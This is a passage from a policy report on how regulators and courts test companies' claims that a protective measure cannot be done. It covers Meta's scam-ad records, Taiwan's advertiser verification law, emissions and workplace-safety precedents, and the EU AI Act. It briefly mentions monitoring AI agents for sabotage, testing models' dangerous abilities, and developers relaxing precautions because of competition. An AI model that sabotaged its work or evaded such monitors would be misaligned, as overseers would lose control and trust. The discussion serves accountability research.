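| Training data | Nobody has shown a leading model trained only on openly licensed text | The alternative to unlicensed text is century-old books |
| Watermarks | Replacing a quarter of the words makes most marks undetectable | A mark is too fragile to be worth releasing |
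| Unmarked text | No detector has proved reliable across writers, models and edits | Detectors do not work at all |
| Personal facts | No method reliably deletes a fact from a trained model | A developer cannot stop its product from repeating the fact |

The *Raine* case has no row because no independent test has compared the two safeguards.

A claim that something cannot be done is more credible when people with good reason to disprove it have tried and failed. Companies that sell detectors would profit from one that always works, and developers would avoid complaints and lawsuits if they could delete facts from models cheaply. Both have had years to succeed and have not. The claim that leading models cannot be trained on licensed text alone has not been tested this way. Universities cannot afford to train such a model, and the laboratories that can afford it have little reason to prove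 that they could have asked permission.

Whether the developer controls the obstacle also matters. No company can make human and AI writing differ more than they do, but OpenAI could choose whether to release a watermark. It released one once European law required a mark, although editing could still remove it.

The speaker's interests are a weaker guide to whether such a claim is true. GPT-NL's team had nothing to gain by telling publishers that it could not retrain the model whenever one of them left, so its statement is more believable. But OpenAI had something to gain from keeping its watermark unreleased, and its warning about editing was still true.

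## How can unequal effort inside a company be measured?

Outsiders can refute a claim that a task is impossible by completing it, but they learn little about how hard the company tried. To find out, they need the company's records of its work on the task. Those records mean little alone, because nobody can say in the abstract how much effort is enough, so an investigator also needs the company's records for the comparison task from the same period.

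### A record for two tasks

The betting company's records might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Entry | Bet ranking | Debt detector |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60 person-months | 12 person-months |
| Computing power | 20,000 chip-hours | 4,000 chip-hours |
| Budget | $1.5 million | $300,000 |
| Time from approval to launch | 4 months | 16 months |
| Errors tolerated | 19 in 20 offers may fail to produce a bet | 1 in 10 flagged customers may turn out not to be in debt |
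| Who can veto the launch | Head of marketing | Heads of marketing, finance and legal, each alone |

The company spent five times as much staff time, computing power and money on ranking bets. That looks like neglect of the debt detector, but the ranker may simply have been a bigger job. To allow for this, the investigator can divide the effort on each task by its difficulty, measured as the person-months a skilled outside team would need to build a working version. The relative effort is

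R = (Eₚ / Dₚ) ÷ (E꜀ / D꜀)

where E is the staff time spent, D is the difficulty, and the small letters stand for the protective and the comparison task. If R is 1, the company put in equal effort for the size of the job.

Suppose the ranker would take the outside team 40 person-months. With the company's spending unchanged, R is 1 if the debt detector would take 8 person-months, 0.2 if it would take 40, and 0.1 if it would take 80. The complaint of neglect fails when R is 1. Estimates of difficulty can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, so an R of 0.5 is weak evidence of neglect, while an R of 0.1 is hard to explain by bad estimates alone.

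The lower half of the table matters even if R is 1. The company had 15 people at a time working on the ranker but averaged fewer than one on the detector, so most of the 16 months was probably spent waiting. The company is partly justified in demanding more accuracy from the detector, because a mistaken call about debt does more harm than a wasted offer. A veto costs no money and so appears in no budget, but it can waste all the earlier work. The record should therefore list each time someone stopped or delayed a launch, and why.

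### Meta's record on scam ads

Companies rarely let outsiders see such records. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented exception. Reuters reviewed internal documents that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety staff wrote over about four years. The Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the resulting stories. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". Reuters saw only a selection of Meta's documents, so the table is incomplete.

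| Entry | What Reuters found in the documents | Meta's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | By early 2023, Meta had laid off everyone on a team that handled advertisers' concerns about brand rights | Layoffs occurred, but Meta has substantially expanded its staff working on scam ads in recent years |
| Computing power | Meta told safety staff to limit their use of computing and "keep the lights on" while it put resources into virtual reality and AI | None reported |
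| Budget | In the first half of 2025, the team vetting suspect advertisers could not take actions costing more than 0.15% of revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
| Time to launch | Meta could verify all advertisers in any country in under six weeks | Verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside tools with more impact |
| Errors tolerated | Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud | Charging suspects more made them less competitive, and scam reports fell |
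| Veto | Before closing some accounts, safety staff wanted to confirm that colleagues working on ad growth would not object | The numbers in the document were not final, and Meta removed many dozens of accounts |

The 95% rule, which Reuters reported in November 2025, implies a judgment about how much each kind of mistake matters. If the system's probabilities are accurate, 19 in 20 of the advertisers it rates at exactly 95% are fraudsters. A 95% threshold makes sense only if banning one honest advertiser does as much harm as banning 19 fraudsters does good.

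Meta might defend that ratio for bans, since wrongful suspensions do happen. *90 percent of suspended social media accounts restored* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that Meta promised in June to find and restore accounts it had recently suspended by mistake in Taiwan. But the ratio would not justify withholding a milder measure such as an identity check. Meta instead charged suspects below the threshold more in its ad auctions, selling fewer scam ads but earning more from each. Stone said testing showed fewer scam reports and a slight decline in total ad revenue, so the higher prices did not fully make up for the lost sales.

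Reuters also found that a small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, while some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500. This may be a double standard, but the totals alone can't establish that, because an advertiser that runs a thousand times as many ads will collect more flags at the same rate of misconduct. A fair comparison would use flags per ad, which the stories do not include.

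The revenue limit was small compared with the income at stake. It was 0.15% of revenue, or $135 million on the half-year's $90 billion. According to a November 2024 document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads with "higher legal risk", so the team could have removed about 4% of that income before reaching the limit. Legitimate ads blocked by mistake also counted toward the limit, so every error used up part of the allowance for blocking fraud. Reuters reported that Meta expected about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, to come from ads for scams and banned goods. Stone called that estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower because many of the ads were legitimate, but he declined to give a new one.

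The clearest evidence that more effort produced better results comes from Meta's business in China, where agencies sell ads aimed at users abroad. In 2024 Meta set up an anti-fraud team, and in the second half of the year the share of its China revenue that came from banned ads fell from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies. By mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%, though part of the rebound may be due to the new agencies rather than the loss of the team.

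According to a document from late 2024, the team had been "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Stone added that Meta's automated systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners over 18 months.

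Meta usually answers criticism with numbers like these. In November 2025 it said it had removed more than 134 million scam ads that year and cut user reports of them by 58% over 18 months. The first figure measures activity, but without knowing how many scam ads got through, nobody can tell whether Meta removed most of them or only a small share. The fall in user reports is better evidence because it concerns results. But people may stop reporting if nothing happens, and in 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

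Regulators have begun to ask about effort directly. In December 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) called for advertiser verification and adequate training and resources for the people who review ads. According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), Meta "firmly" rejected the preliminary finding and said it had taken down 159 million ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year.

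### Checking who the advertisers are

Universal verification means a platform checks the identity of every advertiser before running its ads. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Meta had estimated this would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. Based on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, the cost would be about 1.2% of revenue and the lost revenue up to $7.9 billion. Meta adopted what its staff called a "reactive only" stance, under which it would verify all advertisers only where lawmakers required it. Staff had planned to announce a voluntary programme in 2025, but the leadership changed its mind.

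Meta already checked identities for other purposes, which provides an unusually good comparison. Since 2018 it had required political advertisers in the United States to show an identity document and confirm an American address. It also sold businesses a badge, which included an identity check, for up to $349.99 a month, and managers feared that verifying everyone would reduce this income. Google had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. The remaining difficulty was mostly scale and cost, since checking every small business in every country is a bigger job than checking those that volunteer and pay.

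Meta has not claimed that it cannot verify advertisers, so this evidence does not show that it made a false claim. Stone denied that the company was trying to stall regulation and said that 70% of its revenue now came from advertisers it considers verified, compared with 55% for 2024 in the documents. The records show a choice about cost, and some of that cost deserves little sympathy because part of the 4.8% would be money from fraudsters. An effort record should separate that money from the income lost when honest advertisers give up on the paperwork.

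### What happened when Taiwan required it

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes one condition and researchers compare what happens before and after. Taiwan's law comes close to providing one, because it changed Meta's incentives while the technology for checking identities changed far less.

In 2023 Taiwan ordered platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta told regulators that it needed more time, which is the closest it came to claiming incapability. The regulators agreed but were still dissatisfied months later. Global Compliance News' *Taiwan new anti-fraud regulations for online advertising platforms* (2024) reports that a broader law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, took effect on 31 July 2024. This law required platforms to verify all advertisers. Meta's staff wrote that the fine would be $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. They calculated that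 fines could exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan and that leaving would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify advertisers before the deadline.

The speed casts doubt on Meta's earlier request for time, although that request could have been honest if the six-week estimate dates from after Meta had built the system for Taiwan, as it may. By November 2025, Meta was enforcing the requirement when people bought ads. When Horwitz bought test ads promising a 10% weekly return, Meta's system ran them in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, but did not let him choose Taiwan or Singapore, which also requires verification.

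Compliance was incomplete. Digital Watch's *Taiwan targets Facebook scam ads with new penalties* reports that Huang Yen-nan, then the digital minister, planned penalties because Meta was failing to enforce real-name verification. Taiwan issued the first fine, NT$1 million (about $33,000), in May 2025 for two ads that lacked the required details about who was behind them, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Within weeks, it fined Meta NT$15 million for 23 more cases, according to TRT World's *Taiwan fines Meta with over $512,000 for lacking advertiser transparency* (2025). That summer, Taipei's city government reported another 1,763 cases. TVBS News says that 1,686 of them lacked proper advertiser details and that Meta had removed 95% of the content.

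Taiwan fined Meta a total of about $590,000 in 2025, just over three times the penalty Meta's staff had expected for a single ad. The threat of fines evidently had more effect than the fines themselves. In August 2026 the ministry imposed two more fines of NT$5 million each. Meta replied that it had dealt with over 99% of reported links within the required 24 hours, according to 三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*.

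### Why the estimates of the effect differ

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter regulation had cut investment scam ads by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94% in about a year. Meta's own tests measured something different, the effect of verification on scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore, and found a reduction of at most 29%, so both sets of figures can be right.

Meta measured the immediate effect of verification on scam ads in general, while the ministry measured the change in two kinds of ad after a year. During that year, Taiwan also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads, opened a portal for public reports and formed partnerships to detect scams. If both figures applied to the same 100 ads, verification would have removed 29, and everything else would have had to remove 67 of the remaining 71. The ministry has given AI much of the credit, saying it helped reduce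 fake celebrity ads from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000 (Taipei Times, 2025). May 2024 was before the law took effect, and a count that starts near a peak tends to show a large fall whatever the cause.

The effect of verification may also grow over time, because a fraudster whom Meta bans would need a new identity document to return, not just a new name. A test of the immediate effect would miss most of this benefit.

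According to police figures, Facebook removed more than 38,000 scam ads in Taiwan in the first quarter of 2025 (Taiwan News), and Meta removed 26,074 in the second (Taipei Times, 2025). That is a fall of about a third, but removals depend on how many ads the police report as well as on how many are running. Ad counts also do not measure harm. Taiwan's cabinet reported that money lost to scams surged between March and May 2025, after the number of reported cases had fallen (TVBS News).

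When verification blocked an advertiser in Taiwan, Meta's system showed the same ads more often to users in other countries. A document from March 2025 noted that the revenue moved with the ads and that the harm would too. If 29 of every 100 scam ads disappeared from Taiwan and 20 of those reappeared abroad, the worldwide total would fall by only 9. A researcher who compared Taiwan with its neighbours would overstate the effect, because they would count a displaced ad twice, once as a decrease in Taiwan and once as an increase in a neighbouring country.

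Taiwan is a poor guide to what verifying advertisers worldwide would cost Meta. Meta recovered much of the revenue it lost there by showing the ads in other markets, which it could not do if it verified advertisers in all of them. But worldwide verification would also reduce fraud by more than the results in Taiwan suggest, because fraudsters could not move to another country.

### Safety work at AI laboratories

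Nothing comparable to Meta's documents has become public about safety work at AI laboratories, so outsiders mostly have to rely on promises. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI never gave it anything close to 20% and repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

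These accounts come from people who had left OpenAI or would not give their names, and the four years run until July 2027. OpenAI could say that it moved the work to other teams and still had time to keep its promise. The larger problem is that the pledge was hard to check. It covered a fifth of the computing power "secured up to then", which is a fixed amount, so its share of the total shrinks as OpenAI adds capacity. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 capacity would be 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four. If the pledge instead meant a fifth of one year's computing, spread over four years, the team would get only 5% of the 2023 capacity each year.

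Vaguer promises are even harder to check. Issue One's *Big Tech's Broken Promises* records that Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, told the Senate in 2018 that the company was "investing heavily in people and technology" to keep users safe. Meta, Facebook's owner, cut many of those investments in 2023. Sandberg's testimony gave no amount or end date, so the cuts did not strictly contradict it.

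Laboratories do not report safety staff or spending using a common definition. An outsider can count job titles or the researchers named on safety papers, but these counts depend on what a company calls safety and how much it publishes. They also don't measure the effort spent on any particular protective task. It would be more useful to compare a company's records for two similarly difficult projects, such as a system that monitors AI agents for sabotage and a coding agent. Those records would include how much training each received and whether the monitor's failure could stop the coding agent's release. Anthropic provided information of this kind when it stated that it did not optimise its models directly for safety-specific tasks.

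### Shared work, cheap fixes and tidy records

Much work at a laboratory serves both safety and profit. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers grew largely out of safety research, and it also made chatbots that people would pay for. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 work only on safety and 150 work on projects that serve both purposes. It can truthfully put its safety staff at 5% or 20%. A record should report the shared work separately and give the range. If a laboratory cites shared work as proof of its effort on safety, an investigator can ask what happened when the two purposes conflicted, such as when a safer version of a model sold less well.

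Some protective tasks need little spending. If one engineer can add a crisis line to a chatbot in a week, the company deserves no blame for spending only a week on it. The investigator should first check whether the protective task is done, and ask about effort only if there is a shortfall. High spending does not excuse a failure if most of the money went to a method that staff knew was weak.

A company may also make its efforts look more effective than they are by improving only the results that outsiders check. Meta publishes a searchable Ad Library of the ads on its platforms, and in 2024 it noticed that Japanese regulators were searching it as a simple test of how well the company was tackling scams. According to Reuters, staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. One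 memo reported fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none in the last four days. Staff wrote that the aim was to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not require Meta to verify advertisers, and Meta added the method to a "playbook" for use in other countries.

Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. The removals do reduce fraud, but the regulators' searches stopped being a fair sample of it once Meta began to target them. If 10,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' usual searches would find 1,000 of them, deleting those 1,000 reduces the number of scam ads by 10% and the regulators' count by 100%.

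A company could also manipulate a record of its effort. It could rename a product team "safety", or charge shared computing to the protective project in the month before an inspection. Records that the company needs for its own purposes are harder to manipulate, such as payroll, the logs that assign jobs to its computers, and the messages in which managers approve or refuse a launch. Meta's documents are valuable because its staff wrote them to make decisions. Taiwan's rules create a modest record of this kind. The Taipei Times (2024) reports that platforms showing ads directly to users should review the ads at least four times a year and keep the results for at least three years. An inspector who arrives unannounced can then compare what a company found in its reviews with what it did in response.

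## What does the law ask of a company that says it cannot comply?

An effort record shows how hard a company tried, but not whether the law required it to try harder. The outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof, because showing that compliance is possible can be as hard as showing that it is impossible. Courts faced this problem in cases about car exhausts, factory air and coal mines long before anyone regulated AI.

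### Car exhausts in 1973

In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year. Nobody yet knew how to do this reliably, and Congress meant the deadline to force the industry to find out. Congress also had some reason to distrust the industry, because in 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls, a case they settled.

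The law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the limits for one year. The company applying for the suspension had to establish that the necessary technology was not available. The agency also had to find that the company had made all good-faith efforts to meet the limits, that the suspension was essential to the public interest or public health, and that a study by the National Academy of Sciences had not indicated that the technology was available.

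Five carmakers applied in 1972. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused them all, and four of them sued. The judgment, the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), describes data from about 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and none had been on the road for the 50,000 miles over which a car had to meet them. Ruckelshaus predicted that the companies could comply anyway, using the formula

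emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The court divided the burden of proof. The companies had to produce the test data because they had it, and the data showed that no car had met the limits over its full life. The agency could answer with a prediction that included improvements engineers would make before production began, although the companies had argued that only existing technology counted. But the agency then had to show that its method of prediction was reliable.

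The agency failed to do this. For Ford's cars, it used an average deterioration factor of 0.80 for hydrocarbons, which means that the exhaust would get cleaner as the car aged, and it never explained why. The Academy had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.40 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, just under the limit of 0.41, would emit 0.32 grams per mile at 50,000 miles under the agency's factor and pass, but 1.0 gram under the Academy's, more than twice the limit.

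For Chrysler, the agency left out some of the readings from the car it relied on. General Motors had done little testing of the best type of catalytic converter, so the agency measured the exhaust of a GM car without a converter and calculated what its emissions would be with one tested mainly on Fords. The agency based its whole prediction on one Ford, one Chrysler and the calculated result for one GM car, and it gave no margin of error.

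The court also compared the consequences of the two possible mistakes. If the agency wrongly granted the extra year, pollution would rise only slightly, because the 1974 limits were already strict. If it wrongly refused, it would probably have to relax the limits at the last minute. Ford, which seemed to be ahead of its rivals, would then have built cars that drove worse than theirs, for no benefit. The D.C. Circuit therefore required the companies to show only that the technology was more likely than not unavailable. It thought the agency had been demanding something close to proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

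The court still did not grant the companies their suspension, because Ruckelshaus had not yet decided whether they had acted in good faith or whether a delay would serve the public. It gave him 60 days to reconsider and suggested interim limits. Ford had already offered to meet limits about half as high as those for 1974. The EPA then granted the one-year suspension with interim limits, and most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year.

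The court's treatment of General Motors shows a weakness in its rule. GM had little evidence about the best catalyst because it had chosen to concentrate on a different one, and the court counted that lack of evidence against the agency. A company can therefore strengthen its claim of incapability by not testing the most promising method. The good-faith condition could have prevented this only if the agency had examined what GM had tried and why.

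Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed that the decision should go back to the agency, but doubted that judges could assess deterioration factors at all. He would have left the technical argument to people who understand it, by requiring the agency to let the companies challenge its method, with some cross-examination, before it decided.

### What "feasible" means in American workplaces

American workplace law requires the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to set limits on toxic substances that ensure, "to the extent feasible", that no worker suffers lasting harm. Courts have divided feasibility into technical and economic feasibility. In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), which concerned lead in factory air, the D.C. Circuit set out what the agency must show for each.

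To establish that a limit is technically feasible, OSHA must show a reasonable possibility that a typical firm can meet it in most of its operations. OSHA may rely on equipment that exists only as an idea, if firms could develop it before the deadline. To establish economic feasibility, OSHA must estimate the costs and show that they probably won't threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, even if some weak firms close.

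Once OSHA has shown both, the law presumes that firms can comply, and an employer that says otherwise has to prove it. Proving it reduces the employer's duty, but the employer must still install whatever controls do work and give workers respirators to make up the difference. By the same reasoning, a platform whose scam detector is too inaccurate for bans but good enough for identity checks would still have to use it for those checks.

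OSHA blamed much of the difficulty in the five worst-affected industries on firms that had never tried even basic controls, so the high lead levels in their factories were poor evidence of what was possible. But the agency could not assume that every industry was the same. The court sent back its findings for some industries, and six of those challenged the new findings too (D.C. Circuit, 1991).

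The U.S. Supreme Court considered costs a year after the lead case, in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). Cotton dust had given at least 35,000 current and retired mill workers the most disabling form of a lung disease. The industry argued that OSHA had to show that the benefits of its dust limits justified their cost, which the agency put at $656.5 million. The Court disagreed, holding that "feasible" means "capable of being done" and that Congress had already put workers' health before cost.

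The feasibility requirement still protected the industry from impossible demands. OSHA had rejected a union proposal for a limit half as high in yarn-making because the industry lacked the technical means to meet it. The agency also set a looser limit for weaving, where it thought engineering controls might not be enough even with massive spending.

### Britain's reverse burden

British law applies a different test and puts more of the burden on the employer. In the 1940s, part of an underground roadway in a coal mine collapsed and killed a Mr Edwards. The National Coal Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to *Reasonably Practicable*, a set of slides published by the Barbados labour department. His widow won in the Court of Appeal in 1949.

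CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that the mine owner had a duty to make the roadway secure and could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not "reasonably practicable". "Reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it, and has a defence only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

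Parliament later put the same burden on defendants in criminal cases. Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974), an employer accused of failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. In 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution, but the minister, Harold Walker, refused. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W* (1975), he reasoned that such defendants would already have considered what protection was practicable, because the law required them to. An employer that has done its duty should therefore already have the evidence it needs.

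Defence lawyers challenged the rule again in the Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021). A nursing home resident had died after scalding water entered her bath. According to the prosecution, the valve meant to control the temperature was defective, unserviced and the wrong type. The company's lawyers objected that a jury could convict even if it had a reasonable doubt about whether the company could have done more. They also argued that the prosecution could now prove the point itself, because inspectors have enough powers and courts have enough expert witnesses.

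The court refused permission to appeal, mainly because Britain's highest court had already approved the rule. The Court of Appeal repeated the reasons from an earlier case. A business chooses to enter a regulated activity, knows the facts, and in complicated cases may have the only relevant expertise. If the prosecution had to prove what was practicable, the trial would also turn into an argument about the regulator's proposals instead of the defendant's conduct.

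The employer has to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, and only after the prosecution has proved that the employer owed a duty and exposed someone to a risk.

The British and American tests can produce different results for the same measure. Suppose a protective measure would cost a profitable firm £3 million and prevent harm worth £2 million. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the British test, the firm would probably have to adopt it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. Under the American workplace test, OSHA would disregard that comparison and ask whether the industry could adopt the measure and survive.

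No formula determines when a cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the 1974 act, gives two extreme examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its staff. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is clearly grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. The larger the risk, the more an employer may have to spend relative to the benefit.

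American and British regulators also treat a competitor's success differently. OSHA can set a limit that only the most advanced plants have met, and only in some of their operations. HSE tells its inspectors not to enforce a standard just because a few firms have adopted it. HSE must first recognise it as good practice. Google's early watermark for AI-written text would therefore have been stronger evidence against OpenAI under the American approach than under the British one.

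### The EU's AI Act

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that machines can detect them. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

This exception limits how well the mark must work, but not the duty to add one. A provider can therefore argue that no text watermark survives translation, but it cannot leave its text unmarked for that reason. Because cost is among the factors, a provider may also be able to call a better mark technically infeasible when it is only expensive.

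Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not settle who has to prove whether a better mark on AI-generated content was feasible. In EU competition law, the authority proves the breach and the company proves that it qualifies for an exemption. A similar rule here would require the provider to prove that a better mark was not feasible. The provider could argue that feasibility is part of the duty itself, so the authority must prove that a better mark was feasible. Until a court decides, the best evidence for either side is probably how well other providers' marks work under the same tests. A provider that breaches the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

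The EU amended the act in June 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which complicates the dates. Daws (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* that Article 50 took effect in August, but BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* dates the marking duty to 2 December. The later date probably reflects a grace period for systems already on the market, which the European Commission had included in its original proposal.

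The longest delay affects "high-risk" systems, such as those that score borrowers or screen job applicants. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, puts the delay at sixteen months, moving the main deadline to December 2027. The rules for these systems contain the act's clearest answer to a claim of incapability. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and must demonstrate compliance when an authority has good reason to ask. The European Parliament said in its press release *AI Act* (2026) that the amendments keep the act's main provisions. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, considers the changes more cosmetic than real, and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU has mostly given itself more time.

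The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August. It can demand documents and information from the provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using the provider's programming interface, source code or other means of access. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A false claim of incapability to the Commission could therefore be an offence in itself.

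These powers would have helped in a case like Claude Fable 5, because the Commission could have asked for the records of Anthropic's hidden limits and for access to the model without those limits.

Developers of the most powerful models can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet the act's safety duties. When testing for serious risks, signatories must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the people who might realistically misuse it, and must give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. A developer that tested a model with a few plain prompts could not use the result to claim that the model can't help with a cyberattack. A developer that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies.

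However, the elicitation duty covers only dangerous abilities. It does not require a developer to try equally hard before saying that its model cannot detect scams or recognise a user in distress.

Developers can also use competition as an excuse. Some developers' safety policies contain a "marginal-risk" clause, which lets the developer relax its precautions if rivals release unsafe models. By including one, the developer in effect claims that it cannot be careful alone. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the Commission's AI Office discussed these clauses with the code's signatories in July. The office said that a developer could invoke one only in exceptional circumstances, with suitable evidence and procedural safeguards.

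### American rules on AI

American AI laws mostly regulate what developers disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks or how the developer manages them, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

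A developer that falsely said it could not monitor its models for sabotage might break this rule, but the state's attorney general would have to prove it. An honest mistake would not break it. The law also does not cover a false claim about scam ads or gambling debts, because it applies to catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers also write their own plans, so a developer that says it cannot provide a safeguard can leave it out.

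New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. If given enough access, an auditor could compare a developer's claims with its internal records, which a reader of a published plan cannot do.

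An older Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule could apply to many more claims. It requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim in its advertising before making it. How much evidence the company needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of finding out, and what experts would consider enough.

Companies usually break this rule by exaggerating what a product can do, but its logic also extends to claims that something cannot be done. Suppose a chatbot company tells parents that no technology can detect when a child is using an adult's account. The claim could influence whether they buy a rival product that offers such detection, so the company should have evidence for it. A company that had never tried to detect children and had not looked at the research would have trouble showing a reasonable basis.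 But a statement made only to a regulator is not advertising, so the rule would not cover the betting company's reply.

The FTC can also demand evidence. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, though a subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing. The FTC can use subpoenas to obtain the kind of internal documents that outsiders saw in Meta's case only because someone leaked them.

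Lenders face the strictest rule. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected borrower to specific reasons, but some lenders use algorithms too complex for them to explain. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a 2022 circular that a lender's failure to understand its own method is no defence. That excuse would remain weak even if the bureau withdrew the circular, because the duty to give reasons comes from the Act. Even a lender that truly cannot explain a particular model can comply by using one it can explain.

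### Who has to prove it?

The table compares what happens under each set of rules when a company says "we cannot".

| Rules | Who must prove what | What evidence is enough |
|---|---|---|
| US car emissions, 1970s | The company shows that the technology is unavailable; the agency must then support any prediction to the contrary | Tests on real cars, unless the agency has a reliable method of prediction |
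| US workplace safety | The agency shows general feasibility; an employer must then prove an exception | For the agency, reasonable predictions; for the employer, proof that the controls won't work in its case or for its industry |
| British workplace safety | The prosecution proves a risk; the employer proves that it could not reasonably have done more | Gross disproportion between sacrifice and risk, on the balance of probabilities |
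| EU marking of AI content | Unsettled | Probably a comparison with the state of the art |
| EU general-purpose models | A developer outside the Code of Practice must demonstrate compliance; the Commission can test the model | Documents, plus evaluations with strong elicitation for dangerous abilities |
| California's SB 53 | The state proves that a statement was false or misleading | A reasonable statement made in good faith is a defence |
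| FTC advertising rule | The company must have support before it speaks; the FTC must prove that it didn't | A reasonable basis, which varies with the claim |
| US credit decisions | Inability to explain is no defence | None |

The older rules put at least part of the burden of proof on the company because it has the information. That reason is even stronger for AI, since only the developer may have the unmodified model, the training records and the computing power for a proper test. The main objection is that an honest company could lose because it can't prove that no method would work. The British rule largely meets this objection because the company only has to show that it probably had no further reasonable measures to take, which it can support with a record of what it considered and why it stopped.

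A heavier burden of proof would suit some claims better than others. A large platform can document why it rejected an identity check at little cost, but a small developer could spend more on proving that a safeguard is impractical than the safeguard is worth. As with the carmakers, some mistakes are also more serious than others. If a regulator wrongly believes a company that says it cannot offer a crisis line, people may die, whereas wrongly making the company try may waste a few weeks' work. Wrongly requiring a safeguard that involves retraining a large model would waste much more, so the regulator should need better evidence before requiring it.

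Congress required carmakers to have made all good-faith efforts to comply before they could be excused. None of these AI rules includes that condition. SB 53 mentions good faith only in relation to a developer's statements.

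## How could a regulator test a claim of incapability?

A regulator can test a claim of incapability directly if it decides what would count as proof before anyone sees a result. Suppose a country requires chatbots to give users under 16 a more protective version. The operator of a chatbot with 10 million users replies that it cannot recognise them. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

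### Fixing the terms in advance

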